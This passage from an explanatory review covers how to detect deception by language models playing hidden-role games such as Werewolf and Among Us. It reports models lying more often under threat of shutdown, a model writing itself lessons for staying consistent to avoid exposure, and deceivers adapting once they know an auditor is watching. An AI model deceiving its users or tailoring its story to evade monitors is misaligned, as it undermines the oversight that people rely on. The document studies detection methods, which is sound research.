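For impostors, by contrast, the filter raised the share of meeting messages containing a deceptive alibi from 17.8% to 54.6%, apparently by getting them to use cover stories prepared by the software. Without the filter, crewmates' hallucinations (26.3%) were more common than impostors' deceptive alibis, but with it the alibis were seven times as common as the hallucinations. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since impostors can hallucinate too. Still, they suggest that one change to the software could determine whether false statements point towards impostors or away from them.

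Mirakhor also asked the players, before and after each discussion, how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. An impostor's success at deceiving is then

ΔS = average over crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

If the crewmates' average suspicion of Ana rises from 30% to 40%, for example, ΔS is −0.10. When each model played against copies of itself, ΔS was negative for all 21, so discussion made impostors look more suspicious. As the thesis describes it, however, the software also compares location claims with the true record and adds "lie detected" or "confirmed" to the listeners' instructions. Ordinary players lack this check, and with it a false alibi could fail however well it fitted the impostor's earlier claims. The negative scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the impostors lied badly.

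### Why the results differ

| Study | Models playing | Who looked for deceivers | Help for the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | not named | the other players | private reasoning, running suspicion scores |
| Kao and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo, from the transcripts | the transcript so far |
| Bauer | five open-weight models | Llama 3.3 70B, after each round | recent messages, private reasoning, own notes |
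| Mirakhor | 21 models, some from 2026 | the other players | ledger, filter, prepared alibis, lie labels |

Kao and colleagues' finding that models are hard to detect doesn't contradict Bauer's finding that they hide their roles poorly, because the studies differed in so many ways. In Mafia, a deceiver has to defend itself against accusations, while the Hitler player in Secret Hitler can succeed by agreeing with everyone. The judges also differed, and a weak judge makes any deceiver look skilled. GPT-4o and Bauer's five models are all old by now.

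Win rates alone don't show how well a model deceives. In Mirakhor's games between different models, ratings based on crewmate wins correlated strongly with the ability to identify impostors (0.81), but ratings based on impostor wins correlated only weakly with lowering the crew's suspicion (0.22). An impostor can also win by staying out of sight until time runs out. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving. That pattern would favour auditors if it continued, but the lie labels make it hard to tell how these models would deceive in an ordinary game.

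### When is a model's contradiction a lie?

If a model says it was in Storage and later says it was in Electrical, you can't tell from the two statements which one it believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is a basic obstacle to testing any deception detector, because a test needs examples that researchers can confidently label honest or deceptive. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

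It can be hard to tell whether a language model's denial is strategic or habitual. A model may deny being a werewolf simply because it has learned to answer such questions with a denial, without any idea of what the other players believe. Its words could be identical to those of a player who has worked out what the others know.

Models also readily play characters. In one test scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. It lied to the President, but surrounded the lie with descriptions of its own posture and voice, like an author writing a scene. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. A model playing the werewolf is in a similar position, since its instructions tell it to mislead the village. Whether the model is only acting out a role hardly matters to an auditor who just wants to find the werewolf, but it does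 matter when researchers present success in a game as evidence that their method would catch an AI system deceiving its users.

A prompt can change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to give up that identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini says in one conversation that it is Gemini and in another that it is Qwen, the statements conflict, but it may be sincere in both. A model playing a hidden-role game could also sincerely contradict itself if a faulty summary replaced part of the transcript between two meetings.

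People often infer a belief from a goal and an action. Someone who wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella presumably expects rain. This is difficult with a chatbot, because its goals are uncertain and its only actions are its words. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act, such as coding agents. Hidden-role games also help, because the instructions give each player a goal and the record shows its moves. An impostor that kills Ben in Electrical and then claims to have been in Storage is probably lying, unless the killing has dropped out of its memory.

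Private reasoning can also help, because the label is usually clear if a model writes that it is going to lie about Electrical. But a model can deceive without writing down its intention, and its written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The private labels in Agarwal and colleagues' games have a similar weakness, because they are only the model's own report. The beliefs Mirakhor elicited are about other players' roles, so they don't show whether a speaker believed its own alibi.

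Researchers could call a contradiction a lie only if they knew that the model believed something else when it spoke, and that this belief hadn't changed between the two statements. Calling it strategic deception would also require knowing that the model chose its words for their effect on the listeners. Smith and colleagues recommend changing details of the situation and watching how the model's behaviour changes. This is easier with models than with people, because researchers can replay the same moment many times.

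Suppose a model is playing Ana, who was in Electrical but says she was in Storage. Researchers could add a correct list of her movements to the prompt and replay the meeting. If she now says Electrical, the earlier answer was probably a memory error. If she still says Storage, they could keep the list in the prompt and have Dan announce first that he was in Storage the whole time. If Ana then says she was in a room where no one else was, she is probably adjusting her story to what the others can check. That change is much better evidence of a lie than the original contradiction.

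## Can questioning bring out contradictions, and can deceivers avoid them?

Good questions can bring out contradictions that would not otherwise appear in a transcript. But the methods that work best in interviews depend on surprise, separate rooms and withheld evidence, which players in a hidden-role game mostly lack. Deceivers can also learn which signs the auditor looks for and avoid showing them.

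An auditor that only reads is limited to the claims players happened to make. If Ben never said where he was, there is nothing to check. If the auditor can ask questions, it can get a claim from him and put the same question to everyone so that the answers are comparable. It should ask everyone even if it suspects only Ben, because asking him more questions than the others would give him more chances to misspeak, which would tend to confirm the suspicion.

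### Questions nobody rehearsed

Liars usually prepare for the obvious questions. When asked about something their story left out, they have to invent an answer on the spot, while a truth-teller can search their memory. Two liars who do this separately will often give different answers.

*Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009) tested this on pairs who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs were lying. The interviewer saw each person alone and began with predictable questions, then made unexpected requests, first for where things were and the order of events, and finally for a drawing of the restaurant. Liars' answers matched their partners' less well than truth-tellers' did, but only on the unexpected questions. Classifying people by how well their answers matched was up to 80% accurate, with drawings working best. If that accuracy was the same for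 liars and truth-tellers, a poor match had a likelihood ratio of 4, enough to raise suspicion from 33% to 67%.

Unexpected questions can also affect a liar who has no partner. In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers*, 40 truth-tellers carried out five tasks in a room, while 40 liars only watched the room through a window and then claimed to have done five tasks. The interviewer followed each predictable question with a harder one on the same theme that shifted the viewpoint in space or time. The harder questions reduced the detail in liars' answers more than in truth-tellers'. However, this result concerns detail rather than contradictions, and a short answer gives an auditor less to compare.

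Questions about reasons suit Werewolf better than questions about physical details such as furniture. CREST's *Interview Tactics* mentions a study in which liars gave more detail than truth-tellers about outcomes, but less about the process behind them. The group could ask a player who claims to be the Seer why they inspected Ben instead of Cara. A real Seer can usually explain the choice they made during the night, while a false Seer has to invent a reason that fits what they said about Ben and Cara the day before.

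The surprise wears off if the same group asks this in every game. The method sometimes fails even when it is new. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, an interviewer intercepted people on their way to install a program on a network computer. Some planned to install a virus and had a cover story. Unexpected questions produced longer answers, but liars' and truth-tellers' answers did not differ in plausibility or detail.

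Listeners may also miss a real difference between liars and truth-tellers. In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) interviewed children aged 10 to 12 and found that liars and truth-tellers differed in their willingness to answer unexpected questions. Adults who watched these interviews were no better at judging who was lying than adults who watched children answer predictable questions.

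### Drawings and simultaneous answers

A change of format makes it harder to repeat a rehearsed story. Someone can describe a restaurant without deciding how far the table was from the door, but they have to place the table somewhere to draw it. *Using Sketch Drawing to Induce Inconsistency in Liars* (Leins, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) compared people's drawings with their spoken answers. In one experiment, judging by consistency correctly classified up to 80% of truth-tellers and 70% of liars, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. In the other, it correctly classified up to 100% of truth-tellers and 77% of liars. These are the best results from the experiments, so an auditor should expect lower accuracy.

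In Among Us, players could describe their route and then mark it on a printed map, together with everyone they met. Knowledge of the rooms doesn't test a player's story, because every player knows the map. Werewolf players have little to draw, but they could rank everyone by suspicion after their speeches. If someone has just called Dan their main suspect and then ranks him fourth, the others can ask why.

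Drawing is less useful against a liar who knows the place. In one study in *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, all 144 participants spent either ten minutes or thirty seconds in the restaurant they would later use as an alibi, then completed spatial tasks in two interviews. Liars and truth-tellers did not differ in consistency, and liars who had learned about the technique in advance gave more detail than truth-tellers. Similarly, an impostor who walked through Storage before the kill can draw that walk and needs to lie only about when it happened.

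Separate questioning is the hardest method to bring into a game, because players hear each other's answers. If Ana speaks last and knows that Ben was in Storage and Dan in the Cafeteria, she can claim to have been in a room where nobody could have seen her. Changing the speaking order only gives this advantage to someone else. It would be better for everyone to write down an answer before anyone reads one out. This is easy in a text-based game if the software holds back the messages until all have arrived.

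Simultaneous answers don't help much if the partners have already agreed on a story, as werewolves can at night. They can also do honest players a lot of harm. Suppose everyone in the eight-player Werewolf game writes down their role at once, the good players tell the truth, and both werewolves write "villager". Each villager can then rule out the Seer and the Doctor, so the two werewolves must be among the other five people who wrote "villager". The chance that any one of those five is a werewolf rises from 29% to 40%. But no answers contradict each other, and the werewolves now know which players are the Seer and the Doctor and can kill them.

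In another study in *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, 98 people, in pairs who claimed to share a strong opinion, gave arguments for and against it. Truthful partners agreed with each other more when defending their opinion than when arguing against it, while lying partners agreed about equally in both cases. If Ana and Ben both claim to suspect Dan, a group could have each of them write down reasons for and against suspecting him. With only a few sentences from each, however, a small difference would be hard to tell from chance.

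### Holding back evidence

A guilty suspect who doesn't know what evidence the police have will often deny being near the scene. If the interviewer gets a full account before revealing a fingerprint from the scene, the denial contradicts the evidence. A suspect who is shown the fingerprint at the start can include an innocent reason for it in their account. An innocent suspect has less reason to leave anything out, so the timing should matter less.

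A 2006 Swedish experiment by Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues compared police recruits trained to hold back three pieces of evidence until late in the interview with recruits who interviewed in their own way.

| Recruits | Liars judged correctly | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Likelihood ratio of a "lying" verdict | Suspicion after the verdict, from 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 85.7% | 85.0% | 5.7 | 74% |
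| Untrained | 55.0% | 57.1% | 1.3 | 39% |

The recruits gave an overall verdict, so some of the improvement may not have come from contradictions. Later studies support the general idea. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often than innocent ones, and that guilty suspects do so more often when interviewers disclose the evidence late or gradually than when they disclose it early. It also found signs that small studies had inflated some of the effects. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (2024), Polman, Luther and colleagues had 101 people play a thief over a video link. Late disclosure led them to contradict the evidence and themselves more often. All 101 were guilty, so the experiment can't show whether innocent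 people would have done the same.

An interviewer can also reveal evidence in steps, from "somebody saw you in the area" to "a camera shows you entering the building". Each step tempts a liar to adjust the story. In *Making Perpetrators Disclose More Information*, suspects who had to explain conflicts between their story and the evidence tried to stay credible either by changing the story to fit or by sticking to their first version. In a claim log, the first response would appear as a changed story and the second as a conflict with the evidence.

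In a game, this works only with information the deceiver doesn't have. Suppose Ben saw Ana leaving Electrical. If he opens the meeting by saying so, Ana can say that she passed through and noticed nothing. If he first asks everyone to list the last three rooms they visited, she may leave Electrical out. His sighting then contradicts her account. However, the rest of the crew has only his word for it, and an honest Ana might have forgotten the room.

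The group could also ask every player to write down what they think Ben was, and why, before the game reveals whether he was a werewolf. Nobody who wrote otherwise can then claim to have suspected him all along, as Cleo did with Dan. But this doesn't trap the werewolves the way a hidden fingerprint traps a suspect, because they already know what Ben was and can write whatever will look best afterwards. The Avalon player who sabotaged a mission has the same advantage.

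Waiting to reveal evidence is also riskier for players than for the police. A Seer who withholds an inspection result until a suspect commits to a story may die that night without sharing it. An honest player who is visibly withholding something can also look guilty, as the Seer did in the games of Agarwal and colleagues.

### Questioning copies of the same model

Researchers can copy a conversation with a language model and ask a different question in each copy, which is impossible with people. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) call this parallel-world probing and test it with a guessing game. The model picks one object from a list of three to five, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and must keep to it while a user asks yes-or-no questions. After some general questions, the researchers make one copy of the conversation for each object that still fits the answers.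 In one copy they ask whether the object is the apple, in another whether it is the banana, and so on.

All copies share the same past, so a model that keeps to its choice says yes in exactly one of them. If it says no in every copy, no single choice could make all the answers true. The deception rate is the share of games in which this happens:

deception rate = games with "no" in every copy / all games

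Marioriyad and colleagues varied what the model stood to lose. One version of the instructions gave only the rules. Another added that the model loses if it says yes to a question such as "Is your selected object the apple?" A third included a threat to shut the model down if it lost.

| Model | Rules only | Told how it loses | Threatened with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
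| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The contradictions appeared almost only under the threat, which suggests that they weren't ordinary memory errors, but it is less certain that they were lies. The model had to write down its chosen object on every turn. It may have denied the object it had written down, or switched to another object in each copy to escape the question. Both break the rules, but only the denial is a false answer. The deception rate counts both. It also misses some false answers, because it counts a model as honest if it says yes to the wrong object or to two objects.

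The percentages are less precise than they look. Each condition had about 300 games, but these used only ten lists of objects in different orders, and one list of five planets supplied 120 of the games. All three models are also old now.

Nobody can do this with a person. An interviewer can ask about the apple and then the banana, but the person remembers the first answer and can make the second agree with it. Questioning partners in separate rooms comes closest, but they are two people with different memories, so they may disagree even when both are honest.

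Even with models, asking about roles would reveal little, because a werewolf can consistently say yes to "Are you a villager?" and no to every other role. The method would work better on details the deceiver hasn't decided yet. Suppose Ana, played by a model, has just claimed to be the Seer but hasn't said whom she inspected last night. Researchers could ask her whether she inspected Ben in one copy of the game, Cara in another, and so on for every player. A real Seer should say yes in exactly one copy, while a false Seer may say yes in several or none, depending on what seems useful in each. The other players can't run this test because it requires control of the software, and an honest model that has lost track of what happened that night might also fail it.

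### What liars do about it

Liars use other tactics besides rehearsing a story, the one behind Granhag and Strömwall's repeat-versus-reconstruct hypothesis. *Do Suspects Use the Counter-Interrogation Strategies They Say They Use?* describes 299 people who committed a mock crime and then tried to convince an interviewer that they were innocent. The researchers identified fifteen strategies, including staying close to the truth. People's reports of what they had done matched the interview transcripts for only some of these strategies, so a liar who plans to be consistent may still tell an inconsistent story.

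A werewolf who stays close to the truth and is vague about the rest makes few false claims, and those few are hard to check.

Knowing the interviewer's method helps liars somewhat. In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015), researchers told some mock suspects in advance how the interviewer was likely to use the evidence. Guilty suspects who knew this planned differently and chose more open strategies, but were still less forthcoming than innocent ones. Disclosing evidence late might therefore still work on people who know about the tactic, at least if they have had little time to practise against it.

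Language models can write their own advice on avoiding detection. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had GPT-5 mini play ten games of six-player Werewolf against itself, read the complete records and write a set of lessons. The model wrote that "inconsistency is the fastest way to be exposed". It advised itself to settle on a persona before lying, to give the same explanation in every reply and vote, and to explain early why it was staying quiet. It also recommended making a narrow claim about one inspection, including when it happened, rather than a sweeping claim about many nights. A model with these lessons is therefore already prepared for an auditor that asks when events happened.

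With these lessons, GPT-5 mini's werewolves won 67% of 60 games against villagers without them, compared with 37% when neither side had lessons. The lessons cover much more than consistency, so these results can't show how much the consistency advice contributed. That advice may also have come from the instructions for writing the lessons, which mentioned keeping up a consistent false persona and spotting inconsistencies, rather than from the games. With general advice that the model wrote from the same instructions without seeing any games, the werewolves won only 43%, which suggests that the recorded games did help. After later revisions of the lessons, the werewolves won between 47% and 55%.

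When only the villagers had the same lessons, their win rate rose from 63% to 72%, a difference that could be due to chance in 60 games. He and colleagues didn't test games in which both sides had the lessons, which would be closer to a group where everyone knows how the auditor works.

Other advice hurt the side that followed it. GPT-5 mini wrote a strategy from the rules alone, which included voting for a player to see who defended them. Villagers who used the strategy cast only 48% of their votes against werewolves, down from 68%, and won 40% of their games. Werewolves who used it called for such test votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the villagers cast 82% of their votes against them. Testing other players in public can mislead the tester's own side or draw suspicion onto the tester.

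### When everyone knows the auditor is listening

A method that works on unsuspecting deceivers can lose much of its value once they know about it. In an invented example, an auditor finds contradictions in 20% of deceivers and 5% of honest players, a likelihood ratio of 4. Once everyone knows about the auditor, deceivers take more care and only 6% of them contradict themselves, while the honest rate falls to 4%. The ratio drops to 1.5. A contradiction that used to raise the probability that a player is a deceiver from 33% to 67% now raises it only to 43%, and the auditor misses 94% of deceivers. The auditor may still help the village by discouraging werewolves from making false role claims, such as posing as the Seer.

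Honest players will adapt too. An auditor wrongly flags talkative players more often, so an honest player who wants to avoid exile has good reason to talk less, even though the village depends on what its members tell each other.

He and colleagues tested the extreme case by replaying 270 games of Werewolf without discussion. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. The werewolves won 73% of games instead of 56%. When each player reasoned privately instead of speaking, the werewolves still won 69%, so the village mainly suffered from the loss of shared information. An auditor would make players quieter but not silent, so the damage should be smaller.

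Pressing honest players to explain themselves can also do harm. In Chameleon, four players know a secret word and the fifth, the Chameleon, has to hide not knowing it. Each player gives a clue, and the group then discusses whom to suspect. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue when they knew it, but they named it in the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games respectively, usually while explaining why the clues made sense. After such a leak, a caught Chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games, compared with 15% when nobody had named it. The instructions didn't warn players that the Chameleon could read their messages, which may have made the leaks more common. But a Seer who has to justify a vote in Werewolf faces a similar problem.

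### Can an auditor record vagueness instead?

If deceivers avoid contradictions by refusing to commit, an auditor can record the refusals. Interviews studied by Masip and colleagues give this some support, since evasive answers identified guilty suspects much better than mismatched answers did. But the innocent suspects in those interviews had no secret to protect, whereas the Seer and the Doctor do and may therefore be evasive too.

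Suppose an auditor in the eight-player game flags anyone who avoids a direct question about their role or what they did at night. In this made-up example, it flags 60% of werewolves, 20% of plain villagers, and 80% of Seers and Doctors. One villager wants to use these flags to judge the other seven players.

| Other players | Number | Flagged on average | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | 2 | 1.2 | 35% |
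| Plain villagers | 3 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Seer and Doctor | 2 | 1.6 | 47% |

A player flagged for evasiveness is more likely to be the Seer or the Doctor than a werewolf, even though werewolves avoid the question three times as often as plain villagers. If the village exiles people for being evasive, it will often remove the players it needs most.

The auditor can reduce this risk by noting which questions each player refused to answer. A Seer has a good reason not to name their role, but much less reason to be vague about whom they voted for yesterday. A refusal to explain a vote is harder to judge, because the real reason may be an inspection result that the Seer can't reveal yet. The auditor should also accept "I don't remember" or "I'm not sure yet" from a player who gives definite answers to other questions. Treating every hesitation as evasion would teach honest players to sound more certain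 than they are, which would produce more false claims and contradictions.
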